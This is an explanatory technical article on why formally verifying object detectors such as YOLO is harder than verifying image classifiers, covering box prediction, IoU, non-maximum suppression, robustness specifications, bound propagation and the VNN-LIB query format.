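# Why object detectors such as YOLO are harder to verify than image classifiers

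## What a detector computes and what verifying a network means

An object detector finds the objects in an image and marks where each one is. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "car" or "person") and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. An image classifier returns only one score per class for the whole image, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Both are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants are learned from images that people have labelled. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of detectors that dates from 2016 and runs fast enough for live video. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though they develop it themselves at the company Ultralytics.

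Formally verifying a network means proving that it keeps a stated property for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. This difference matters because tiny changes to an image can make a network go wrong. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows a street scene in which YOLO detects objects in the original photograph but misses them after a change too slight to see. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* that most verification methods target classifiers. These methods do not carry over easily to detectors because of what a detector computes.

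### From pixels to candidate boxes

*YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced YOLOv2, and verification researchers still use variants of it. Its input is an image of 416 × 416 pixels with three colour values each, or 519,168 numbers. The image first passes through the backbone, the layers that turn pixels into features. YOLOv2 takes its backbone from a network called Darknet-19. The backbone's convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and its five max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small patch, each halving the width and height. The result is a grid of 13 × 13 cells, with a long list of feature values in each cell. Redmon and Farhadi chose 416 pixels over the earlier 448 to get an odd number of cells along each side, so that a single cell covers the centre of the picture, where large objects tend to be.

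The head, the last few layers, turns these features into boxes and scores. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a head that returned just four numbers could describe only one box, and the number of objects in an image isn't known in advance. YOLO therefore returns several boxes for every cell, whatever the image contains, and later steps discard most of them. In the scheme that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, the cell containing an object's centre should detect that object.

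Each YOLOv2 cell has five anchor boxes, which are fixed templates of different shapes and sizes. Redmon and Farhadi chose them by clustering the boxes in the training data, and the five matched real objects about as well as nine hand-picked ones. The head outputs 25 numbers for each anchor box, or 125 per cell. Four of the 25 are offsets that move and resize the template, and one becomes the confidence score. The other twenty are class scores, one for each class in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

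The offsets are not yet a box. If $t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$ are the four offsets, the box's centre $(b_x, b_y)$, width $b_w$ and height $b_h$ are

$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x,\quad b_y = \sigma(t_y) + c_y,\quad b_w = p_w e^{t_w},\quad b_h = p_h e^{t_h}.$$

$c_x$ and $c_y$ are the numbers of cells to the left of this one and above it, $p_w$ and $p_h$ are the anchor box's width and height, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, the middle cell has six cells to its left and six above. If its anchor box is three cells wide and four tall, and the head outputs 0, 0, 0.2 and 0, the predicted box's centre is at 6.5 cells in both directions, which is pixel 208, the middle of the image. The width is 3 × e^0.2, about 3.66 cells or 117 pixels, and the height stays at four cells, or 128 pixels.

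The sigmoid keeps the centre of the box inside its own cell. An older formula let the box from any anchor end up anywhere in the image, which made training unstable, especially early on. The confidence score is also computed with a sigmoid, applied to the fifth number. Training pushes this score towards the probability that the box holds an object, multiplied by how well the box fits that object.

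### Overlap, thresholds and duplicates

The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, or IoU: the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{area}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A) + \mathrm{area}(B) - \mathrm{area}(A \cap B)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If the ground truth, the box a human annotator drew, is a square of 100 × 100 pixels, and the detector returns a square of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the detector's box is also 20 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 6,400, the combined area rises to 13,600, and the IoU drops to 0.47. People usually count a box as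 correct if its class is right and its IoU with the ground truth passes some threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first of these two boxes passes.

YOLOv2 produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes for every image, even one of an empty wall. Two filters reduce them to the final list. One drops every box whose confidence score is below a user-set threshold. The other, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates, because one object usually produces several neighbouring boxes. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it is too high. It then repeats this step with the highest-scoring box that remains, until no boxes are left to examine.

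Suppose three "car" boxes pass the confidence threshold, with scores of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60. The 0.75 box overlaps the 0.90 box with an IoU of 0.67, and the 0.60 box is on the far side of the picture. If NMS deletes at an IoU of 0.5 or more, it removes the 0.75 box and the detector reports two cars. People therefore use IoU to compare a box with the ground truth, while NMS uses it inside the detector to compare boxes with one another. The filters also change the form of the output. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes the network itself as returning a large, fixed number of boxes. Far fewer remain after NMS, and the number differs from image to image.

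### The property a classifier has to satisfy

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 × 32 pixels, so a classifier for it takes in 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores. Pick one photograph $x_0$ that the classifier gets right, and call its true class $y$. Next comes the perturbation set, the changed versions of the photograph for which the answer must stay right. The commonest choice is every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. Local robustness is the property that the output stays correct over the whole of that set:

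$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad f_y(x) > f_j(x) \text{ for every class } j \ne y.$$

The double bars with the ∞ sign stand for the largest change to any single value, and $f_j(x)$ is the score for class $j$. With ten classes, there are nine inequalities, and each compares two numbers that the network outputs directly.

A proof has to cover all the images at once because there are too many to test one by one. Even if each of the 3,072 values could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3^3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits.

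*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines the general problem as deciding whether every input that meets one condition leads to an output that meets another. Verifiers, the programs that try to decide this, often search for an input that breaks the property. The main contest between verifiers, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), states its problems in this reversed form. A robustness problem there describes a failure, in which any other class scores highest, and the verifier proves robustness by showing that no allowed input produces it.

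A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Soundness and completeness are independent. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound but useless. Testing a million random images and then declaring a proof would be unsound, even if the program were rarely wrong.

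The competition's scoring shows how much the field values soundness. A correct answer earns 10 points, an inconclusive one earns none, and a wrong one loses 150. Soundness is difficult to test on hard problems, because nobody knows the right answer when no tool finds a counterexample. One of the contest's problem sets therefore consists of artificial cases, some with hidden counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding. Rounding adds another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues accept that a case right at the boundary can come out either way depending on numerical details.

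### Bounds, and why they come out loose

Most classifiers of this kind use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Liu and colleagues note, so no known method finishes in a reasonable time on every case. Practical verifiers begin with bound propagation, which takes less computation. It goes through the network layer by layer and computes limits on the values each neuron can take over the perturbation set.

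Its simplest version is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Each input's interval runs from ε below its original value to ε above it. A neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum. To find its lowest possible value, IBP takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the opposite. It then applies ReLU to both ends and passes the resulting interval to the next layer. At the output, the verifier needs a lower limit on each of the nine margins $f_y - f_j$. If all nine limits are positive, they prove that the true class has the highest score for every image in the set.

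A negative limit proves nothing, because the limits can be far too pessimistic. Let $x$ be any number from −1 to 1. Two neurons each copy $x$, and a third subtracts the second copy from the first. The result is $x - x$, which is always 0. IBP uses only the intervals of the two copies, both [−1, 1], so it computes the lowest difference as −1 − 1 = −2 and the highest as 1 − (−1) = 2. The interval [−2, 2] is sound because it contains 0, but it is useless for most purposes because it allows for the first copy being 1 while the second is −1, which can never happen. According to *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026), IBP is often too loose because it cannot capture how variables depend on one another. In a deep network nearly every neuron shares inputs with its neighbours, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

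Better methods track formulas instead of just intervals. If the verifier records that both neurons equal $x$, the subtraction gives $x - x = 0$ exactly. No single linear formula describes ReLU, because it bends at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For an input $z$ between −1 and 1, ReLU lies below the line $(z+1)/2$ and above zero, and these two lines replace it in the formulas. At $z = 0$ the true value is 0 but the upper line gives 0.5, so the bounds are no longer exact, though they are usually much tighter than with intervals. The tightest methods in common use, CROWN and its relatives, trace the formulas from the layer in question all the way back to the input. This preserves the dependencies between neurons but takes more time and memory.

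When the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases, a strategy called branch and bound. Suppose the margin to prove positive is 0.3 + $x - x$, where $x$ lies in an interval of length 2. The margin is always 0.3, but IBP treats the two $x$ terms as independent, so its lower bound is −1.7. Splitting the interval in half raises the lower bound to −0.7 on each half, because two numbers from the same half can differ by at most 1. The bound rises to −0.2 with four equal pieces and +0.05 with eight. The eight pieces cover the whole interval and each has a positive lower bound, so the property holds.

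*FocusBranch* (2026) describes branch and bound the same way. The verifier marks a case safe if its bound is positive and unknown otherwise, then splits unknown cases until none remain or it finds a counterexample. The split must ensure that the whole case is safe if every part is safe. Bound propagation alone is incomplete because it may leave a case unknown, but it can become complete inside branch and bound, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, uses this combination and runs on graphics processors.

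Splitting the input range works when there are few inputs, but with 3,072 inputs, splitting each range once would give 2^3,072 pieces. For images, verifiers more often split on neurons. If a ReLU's input could be negative or positive, the verifier treats the two possibilities as separate cases, and in each case the ReLU is a straight line that it can represent exactly. But *k* undecided neurons can lead to as many as 2^*k* cases, and the tighter the bounds, the fewer of those cases the verifier has to check. Loose bounds therefore reduce accuracy and, on a large network, can prevent the verifier from finishing.

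### How much a detector puts out

The table compares the classifier with four detectors, counting each network's raw output before any filtering.

| Network | Numbers in | Numbers out | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | 10 | none |
| Small YOLOv2 in the 2026 competition | 8,112 | 21,125 | 845 |
| YOLOv2, 416 × 416 pixels | 519,168 | 21,125 | 845 |
| YOLOv3, 416 × 416 pixels | 519,168 | 904,995 | 10,647 |
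| YOLO26, 640 × 640 pixels | 1,228,800 | 705,600 | 8,400 |

The competition's detector takes 52 × 52 pixel images and has a much smaller backbone than the original, but its output is the full 125 × 13 × 13, or 21,125 numbers. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, lists the same output size for its own small YOLOv2. The benchmark therefore tests verifiers on an output of realistic size for YOLOv2, but on a network much smaller than a realistic one.

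YOLOv3, introduced in *YOLOv3* (2018), keeps the anchor boxes and offsets but predicts boxes on three grids to detect objects of different sizes. According to *YOLO* (2022), a paper on that architecture, the grids are 52, 26 and 13 cells wide, with three anchor boxes per cell and 85 numbers per box.

YOLO26, released in January 2026, is Ultralytics' latest detector. Like the company's other detectors since YOLOv8, it has no anchor boxes. It predicts one box directly for each cell in three grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, for a total of 8,400 boxes. Each box has four coordinates and, when the network uses the 80 classes of the COCO photo dataset, 80 class scores. There is no separate confidence score, so the class scores also indicate confidence.

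Whether YOLO26 needs NMS depends on which of its two heads is used. Jocher and colleagues present it as a detector that can run without NMS because one head learns to give a single box per object. That head returns at most 300 boxes. In the Ultralytics documentation, however, the default is the older kind of head, followed by NMS, because it scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on COCO's standard accuracy measure. Anyone verifying a YOLO26 detector has to find out first which head is in use, because that changes what must be proved.

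Any of these detectors is harder to verify than the classifier because of the property to be checked, the arithmetic and logic that follow the network, and scale. Somebody must first express "the right list of boxes" as a set of inequalities between scores. The steps after the network include box construction, IoU, thresholds and NMS.

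## Stating what the detector must get right

A classifier fails only by giving a wrong class the highest score. A detector can miss an object, mislabel it, put its box in the wrong place or report an object that isn't there. Researchers have formalized these failures in several ways, and an output that passes under one definition can fail under another.

### The definitions in symbols

Suppose an image contains $m$ objects with ground-truth boxes $G_1, \dots, G_m$. For a changed version $x$ of that image, the detector's final list of boxes is $D_1, \dots, D_n$. Both the boxes and their number $n$ depend on $x$. We write $c(\cdot)$ for the class of a box and τ for the minimum IoU at which a box counts as correct. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", ∀ "for every", ∨ "or" and ∧ "and".

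In this notation, Elboher and colleagues define misdetection as

$$Q_1:\quad n < m \;\lor\; \exists i\,\forall j:\ \mathrm{IoU}(G_i, D_j) < \tau.$$

Either the list has fewer boxes than there are objects, or some object has no box that overlaps it enough. Class plays no part, so labelling a pedestrian as a traffic light is not a misdetection as long as the box fits. Misclassification adds the class:

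$$Q_2:\quad n < m \;\lor\; \exists i\,\forall j:\ \mathrm{IoU}(G_i, D_j) < \tau \,\lor\, c(G_i) \ne c(D_j).$$

Every misdetection is also a misclassification under these formulas, so a proof that rules out $Q_2$ covers both. Overdetection swaps the roles of boxes and objects. It occurs when there are too many boxes, or when some box matches no object:

$$Q_3:\quad n > m \;\lor\; \exists j\,\forall i:\ \mathrm{IoU}(D_j, G_i) < \tau \,\lor\, c(G_i) \ne c(D_j).$$

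A detector that returns nothing at all never overdetects, so a proof against $Q_3$ is worth little on its own.

A detector is robust against a failure if no $x$ in the perturbation set produces it. Negating the formula turns every ∃ into ∀ and every ∀ into ∃. Robustness against misclassification therefore reads

$$\forall x:\quad n \ge m \;\land\; \forall i\,\exists j:\ \mathrm{IoU}(G_i, D_j) \ge \tau \,\land\, c(G_i) = c(D_j).$$

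Liu and colleagues concentrate on one object at a time, with ground-truth box $G$. They say that the object disappears if some $x$ in the perturbation set gives

$$\max_{D \in N(F(x))} \big[\mathrm{IoU}(D, G)\cdot \mathbb{1}(c(D) = c(G))\big] < \tau.$$

$F(x)$ is the network's raw output and $N$ is the post-processing, including NMS, so the maximum runs over the final list of boxes. The factor $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the classes agree and 0 otherwise, and an empty list has a maximum of 0. This definition has no condition on the number of boxes, so the detector may report any number of cars on an empty pavement without affecting the result. An image with five objects needs five separate checks.

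Brückner and colleagues also begin with a single object, but their condition for a correct output is stricter. The detector must return exactly one box. The true class must have the highest score, that score must be at least τ_class, and the box's IoU with the ground truth must be at least τ_IoU. This rules out phantom boxes as well as missed and mislabelled objects. One of their counterexamples shows why the overlap condition matters. Perturbing a photograph of a runway lowers the IoU between a YOLOv3 model's box and the ground truth from 0.89 to 0.11.

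Their verifier, however, replaces NMS with a simpler step that keeps only the highest-scoring box, if its score is above the threshold. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality because any post-processing would keep that box. Suppose NMS leaves a correct runway box with a score of 0.9 and a phantom box with a score of 0.4. The full detector then breaks the exactly-one-box condition, while the simplified one meets it. Brückner and colleagues discuss this possibility and correctly conclude that the simplified detector is at least as accurate. But a proof about the simplified detector shows only that the full detector, with ordinary NMS, still finds the object, and doesn't rule out extra boxes in its output.

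### Two objects and one box

An appendix to the same paper extends the condition to $m$ objects. The list must have exactly $m$ boxes, and every object must have a box of the right class that overlaps it enough. The cases below compare this extension with the other definitions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the boxes are intervals on a line, with length in place of area. Two cars occupy [0, 10] and [4, 14], as when one is parked partly behind the other, and τ is 0.5. All boxes have the class "car" unless the table gives another.

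| Detector's output | No misdetection | No misclassification | No overdetection | No disappearance | Exact count, every object matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 10] and [4, 14] | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| [2, 12] only | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| [2, 12] and [50, 60] | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| [0, 10], [4, 14] and [50, 60] | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
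| [0, 10], and [4, 14] as "truck" | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| nothing | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The box [2, 12] overlaps each car by 8 units, and its union with each is 12 units, so its IoU with each is 0.67. An output with only this box fails the definitions that count boxes. Adding a stray box at [50, 60], where there is no car, brings the count to two, and the output then passes in four of the five columns. The exact-count definition accepts this output even though one box overlaps both cars and the other contains none.

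Requiring robustness against both misclassification and overdetection rules out the stray box, but it can still accept a wrong output when there is a third car. If that car is at [30, 40], the detector could return [2, 12], [27, 37] and [33, 43]. The last two boxes each have an IoU of 0.54 with the third car but only 0.25 with each other, so NMS at a threshold of 0.5 keeps both. There are then three boxes for three cars, every car has a matching box and every box has a matching car, even though the first two cars share one box and the third has two.

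None of the three papers' formulas include one-to-one matching, a rule that gives each object its own box. Writing this rule out directly takes one alternative for each way of pairing boxes with objects, or 3,628,800 alternatives for ten objects and ten boxes.

For many images, the exact-count definition already implies one-to-one matching, because objects of the same class overlap too little for one box to match two of them. The quantity 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, so if one box has an IoU of at least τ with two objects, those objects must have an IoU of at least 2τ − 1 with each other. At τ = 0.75, no box can match two objects of the same class if every such pair in the annotation has an IoU below 0.5. At τ = 0.5, the bound falls to 0, so this argument fails even for objects that merely touch.

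### Some box for each input, or one box for all

Let $R_i(x)$ mean that candidate box $i$ is correct for the changed image $x$: right class, enough confidence and enough overlap. The order of "for all" and "there exists" gives two different properties:

$$\forall x\,\exists i:\ R_i(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists i\,\forall x:\ R_i(x).$$

The formula on the left requires each changed image to have a correct box, which may differ from image to image. The formula on the right requires a single box to be correct for all the changed images, so it implies the formula on the left, but not the other way around.

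The difference appears when an object's centre lies close to the border between two grid cells. In YOLOv2, a box's centre cannot leave its own cell, so the detection may have to switch from one cell's box to the other's as the image is perturbed. Suppose the perturbation is a change of brightness, $t$, from 0 to 1. The left cell's box has a confidence score of 0.8 − 0.5$t$, and the right cell's has 0.3 + 0.5$t$. Both boxes fit the object and have the right class, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. The left box's score falls below the threshold when $t$ passes 0.6, and the right box's score reaches it only at $t$ = 0.4, so neither box is correct for every $t$. But the two scores always add up to 1.1, so at least one is always 0.55 or higher, and the detector finds the object throughout.

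Bound propagation that bounds each score separately cannot prove the "some box for each input" property, because it computes the interval [0.3, 0.8] for both scores, which allows both to be 0.3 at once. Splitting the range of $t$ at 0.5 solves the problem, because the left box scores at least 0.55 on the first half and the right box scores at least 0.55 on the second. Two proofs, each about a fixed box, then establish the property together.

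Liu and colleagues aim to show that each input has some correct box, which may differ between inputs. Their check of NMS looks for a single box that is correct for every output in a set, and they prove that finding one is enough. Not finding one is no evidence that the detector fails, since neighbouring boxes may be correct for different outputs.

The same caution applies to properties that name a box in advance. Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, study a YOLOX detector, a relative of YOLO that looks for walls in underwater sonar images. For one box $b$ that the detector predicts on the original image, with class $p$, they require

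$$y_b^{\text{obj}} \ge \xi \;\land\; \forall l \ne p:\ y_b^{p} > y_b^{l}.$$

The box's confidence score must stay above a threshold ξ, and class $p$ must keep the highest score. This property is almost the same as a classifier's, and it fits existing tools easily. It is too strict because it fails if the chosen box's confidence drops below ξ, even when a neighbouring box still detects the same wall. It is also too lenient because it ignores position, so the box could move off the wall without violating it. Aubard and colleagues did not prove the property for their detector, which was too large. They treat it as satisfied if a search for counterexamples finds nothing within two minutes.

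### Checking class and overlap separately

Verifiers already handle class well, which is a reason to check class and overlap in separate runs. This is valid when there is one object and the network returns exactly one box, because "for every $x$, the class is right and the overlap is sufficient" means the same as "for every $x$, the class is right" together with "for every $x$, the overlap is sufficient".

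Elboher and colleagues use this equivalence in their experiments, which consider only one object because they do not formalize the post-processing. Their procedure runs both queries under a time limit and doubles the limit if the outcome is still undecided. It reports "safe" only if both queries return safe, and "unsafe" as soon as either finds a counterexample. If the underlying verifier is complete, the limit eventually exceeds the time both queries need, so the combined procedure is complete too. With one object and one box, the overdetection formula also becomes identical to the misclassification formula. Elboher and colleagues drop the class from it and reuse their misdetection query. A result for this setting gives no information about phantoms, because the network cannot report a second box.

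When a detector returns several boxes, location and class can't be checked separately. If a street contains one car, the detector might return a well-placed box labelled "truck" and a box labelled "car" around a hedge. A check that some box overlaps the car would pass, and so would a check that some box has the class "car", even though no box meets both conditions. The same box must meet both, along with the condition on the confidence score, so the verifier must check all three together for each box.

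### Reference, threshold and extra boxes

The formulas leave three settings open, one of which is the reference to compare the output with. If the reference is the ground truth, a proof means that the detector is right, but someone must annotate the image, and the property may already be false before any perturbation. The runway network that Elboher and colleagues trained has an average IoU of 0.52 with the annotated boxes, barely above their threshold of 0.5. Brückner and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing their runway test images from those that the detector already gets right. A result such as "robust on 50 of 50 images" then describes the detector's stability only on such images and excludes its ordinary error rate.

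Using the original prediction as the reference, as in the sonar study, requires no annotation, and the property always holds when there is no perturbation. But a detector also passes if its predictions are wrong but stable. The triangle inequality for 1 − IoU relates this reference to the ground truth. If the original box has an IoU of $a$ with the ground truth, and every perturbed box has an IoU of at least $b$ with the original, then every perturbed box has an IoU of at least $a + b - 1$ with the ground truth. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are both 0.8, the guaranteed IoU is 0.6, but if $a$ is 0.52, even a $b$ of 0.95 guarantees only 0.47.

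The IoU threshold determines how far off a box may be. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fraction $s$ of its width has an IoU of $(1-s)/(1+s)$, so it can be off by a third of its width at a threshold of 0.5 and by a seventh at 0.75. IoU also doesn't distinguish boxes that are too small from boxes that are too large. A box around only the upper half of a pedestrian scores 0.5, and so does one that contains the whole pedestrian but has twice the area. No IoU threshold can separate these two errors, although the first is surely worse for a car that has to keep its distance.

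Whether the specification allows extra boxes affects the amount of verification work most. A verifier can show that an object does not disappear with good bounds for the few candidate boxes near it, but to show that nothing extra appears, it has to account for every candidate. YOLOv2 has 845, and each must stay below the confidence threshold, be suppressed by another box in NMS or match a real object. Banning extra boxes also makes the result depend heavily on the annotation, since correctly detecting a car that the annotator overlooked counts as a failure. Whether the ban is worth this effort depends on the use. On a motorway, a phantom obstacle can make a car brake, so a safety requirement there must cover extra boxes as well as missing objects.

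### Writing the property for a verifier

VNN-LIB is the standard text format for giving properties to verifiers. The network comes in a separate ONNX file. A VNN-LIB query describes an input that breaks the property. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that version 1.0 could only be used to ask whether some input satisfies a list of constraints, so the writer has to negate every "for all" statement by hand.

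Here is the main part of a query in the syntax of version 2.0, for an imaginary detector with two input numbers and one fixed box. `Y[0]` is the confidence score, `Y[1]` is the score for "car", and `Y[2]` is the score for "truck".

```
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.4) (<= X[0] 0.6)
             (>= X[1] 0.1) (<= X[1] 0.3)))
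(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.5) (<= Y[1] Y[2])))
```

The first assertion describes the perturbation set. The second is true when the detector fails, either because the confidence drops below 0.5 or because "truck" scores at least as high as "car". Values of `X` that satisfy both assertions are a counterexample.

When the specification concerns one fixed box, any one of several conditions counts as a failure, so the conditions are joined by "or", as for a classifier. When it requires only that some box be correct for each input, a counterexample is an input at which every box fails, and each box can fail in several ways, which gives an "and" of "or"s. According to Ladner and colleagues, specifications in the 2026 competition have the opposite form, an "or" of "and"s. Converting between the forms means listing every combination of failures. With 845 boxes and only two ways for each to fail, low confidence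 or low overlap, there are 2^845 combinations, a number with 255 digits.

Moving part of the property into the network avoids this problem. Extra layers at the end can compute one number per box that is positive exactly when the box is correct, so the query becomes a single "and" of 845 inequalities. Elboher and colleagues add layers of this kind for the IoU condition. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses an easier property, which does not include NMS. According to Ladner and colleagues, it requires at least one box in the network's raw output to keep predicting the same object with sufficient confidence. Brückner and colleagues add that the benchmark's queries target particular anchor boxes and classes and do not assess the whole detector.

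*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the flaws in version 1.0. That version did not formally define its syntax, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants, and it did not define what a query means mathematically. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Users could not specify whether the verifier should assume exact or rounded arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues add that users could not specify properties of the neurons inside the network. People worked around some of these limits by merging several networks into one file, but Roy and colleagues object that the verified file was then no longer the deployed one.

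Version 2.0 allows several inputs and outputs. One example in the paper is a network that returns a bounding box and class scores separately, and YOLOv3's three grids could likewise be three outputs. A query can refer to the values of inner layers. It can also declare the same network twice, so the writer can compare the detector's boxes on any two similar images without choosing a photograph in advance. Another declaration links two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a detector before and after compression for a small chip. A verifier can then reuse bounds from one for the other. The writer must also declare a number type. The type `real` in the query above lets the verifier ignore rounding, but the result may then not hold for the program as it runs.

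The new format still does not make a detector's property easy to write. Its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. A query can avoid the division in IoU by multiplying both sides of the inequality by the combined area, and it can replace the maximum and minimum with "and" and "or". But YOLOv2's box formula uses the exponential and sigmoid functions, which the query language lacks, so that step has to stay in the network file. The language also lacks quantifiers, so a query cannot bound all the input values in one line, as mathematical notation can. It needs a separate lower and upper bound for each value, which comes to 1,038,336 inequalities for a 416 × 416 colour image.

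Adoption has still been quick. Every benchmark in the competition's regular track in 2026 came with a version in the new format, although some tools fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle. In both, the user can state a property with "for all" and apply it to a whole dataset, and a program translates it into verifier queries.

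### From one photograph to every pedestrian

Each property so far concerns one photograph and altered versions of it. "The detector finds every pedestrian" is a claim about all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write down that set as constraints on pixels. Such constraints would themselves be a perfect pedestrian detector. Cordeiro and colleagues note more generally that the set of inputs a network will meet in operation usually has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the images in a dataset. Proving the property in every region still leaves out any pedestrian whose image does not match one in the dataset almost pixel for pixel.

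Researchers recognised this difficulty well before they began to verify detectors. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) divides a verification problem into the system, its environment and the specification of correct behaviour, and lists finding a suitable formalization of all three among the biggest challenges for AI systems. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues survey the kinds of property that people have specified for networks, because verification is most meaningful when the specification is good.

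Detectors often lack even an informal requirement. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ask whether a car's vision system should recognise every object within range of its laser scanner, or every object above a certain size in pixels. Until someone decides, testers have no definition of failure. A requirement to detect every pedestrian, for example, would include one 200 metres away who may be only three pixels wide.

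Some requirements also concern behaviour over time, which a property of a single image cannot express. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian but the software did not assign her a consistent class, so it could not predict her path. One of their example requirements is that the system must assign a class to every new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a street sequence they analyse, a detector breaks this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame.

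Logics for perception make such rules precise. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues propose Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which can express that an object must not change its class from one frame to the next. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, it cannot express spatial relations such as overlap, so it cannot rule out an object that jumps across the picture between frames. Their Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic adds these relations. One of its example rules requires every detected car's box to overlap its own earlier positions by at least 10% of its area for at least three frames.

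Several of these rules need no ground truth, because they test whether the detector's outputs are consistent with one another. When applied to human annotations, they exposed inconsistent labels in public driving datasets, so the ground truth can be wrong too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the logic for monitoring, where a program checks a finished recording and reports where the detector's outputs break a rule. This can show that a detector failed on a particular drive, but it does not prove anything about a different drive, or about the same one in slightly different light.

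## Bounding the overlap between predicted and true boxes

Bound propagation gives bounds on the numbers the network outputs for a box. To prove that the box's IoU with the ground truth is at least τ, the verifier must also propagate those bounds through the IoU calculation. If it uses a crude method for this step, the bounds become too loose to prove properties that are true.

### What interval arithmetic loses

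Let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the left and top edges of the predicted box, and $z_2$ and $z_3$ its right and bottom edges. The ground-truth box has edges $g_0$ to $g_3$ in the same order. When the two boxes overlap, their shared area is

$$A_I = \big(\min(z_2,g_2)-\max(z_0,g_0)\big)\cdot\big(\min(z_3,g_3)-\max(z_1,g_1)\big).$$

The predicted box has area $A_P = (z_2-z_0)(z_3-z_1)$. If $A_G$ is the area of the ground-truth box and $A_I$ is the area where the two boxes overlap, the IoU is $A_I/(A_G+A_P-A_I)$. Computing it therefore involves maxima, minima, products of two unknowns and a division. YOLOv2 applies sigmoids and exponentials before all of these, because its network outputs offsets rather than edges.

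Splitting makes a ReLU exact, but it only reduces the error for products and quotients, because they are curved. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) add in *Verification for Object Detection* that IoU is neither convex nor concave, which rules out the standard shortcuts for finding a function's minimum.

Suppose the ground truth is the square (0, 0, 10, 10), and the verifier has established that each edge of the predicted box is within 1 unit of the true one. The left and top edges are then between −1 and 1, and the right and bottom edges between 9 and 11. Interval arithmetic handles one operation at a time:

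| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Left or top edge of the overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Right or bottom edge of the overlap | 9 | 10 |
| Width or height of the overlap | 8 | 10 |
| Area of the overlap | 64 | 100 |
| Width or height of the predicted box | 8 | 12 |
| Area of the predicted box | 64 | 144 |
| Combined area | 64 | 180 |
| IoU | 64/180 = 0.36 | 100/64 = 1.56 |

The true minimum is 0.64, so the property holds at a threshold of 0.5, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it. The computed upper limit gives no information because it is above 1, the largest possible IoU.

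The lower limit is loose because it combines the overlap of one box with the area of another. An overlap of 64 requires the smallest possible box, (1, 1, 9, 9), and a predicted area of 144 requires the largest, (−1, −1, 11, 11), so no single box has both. The earlier $x - x$ example loses precision in the same way.

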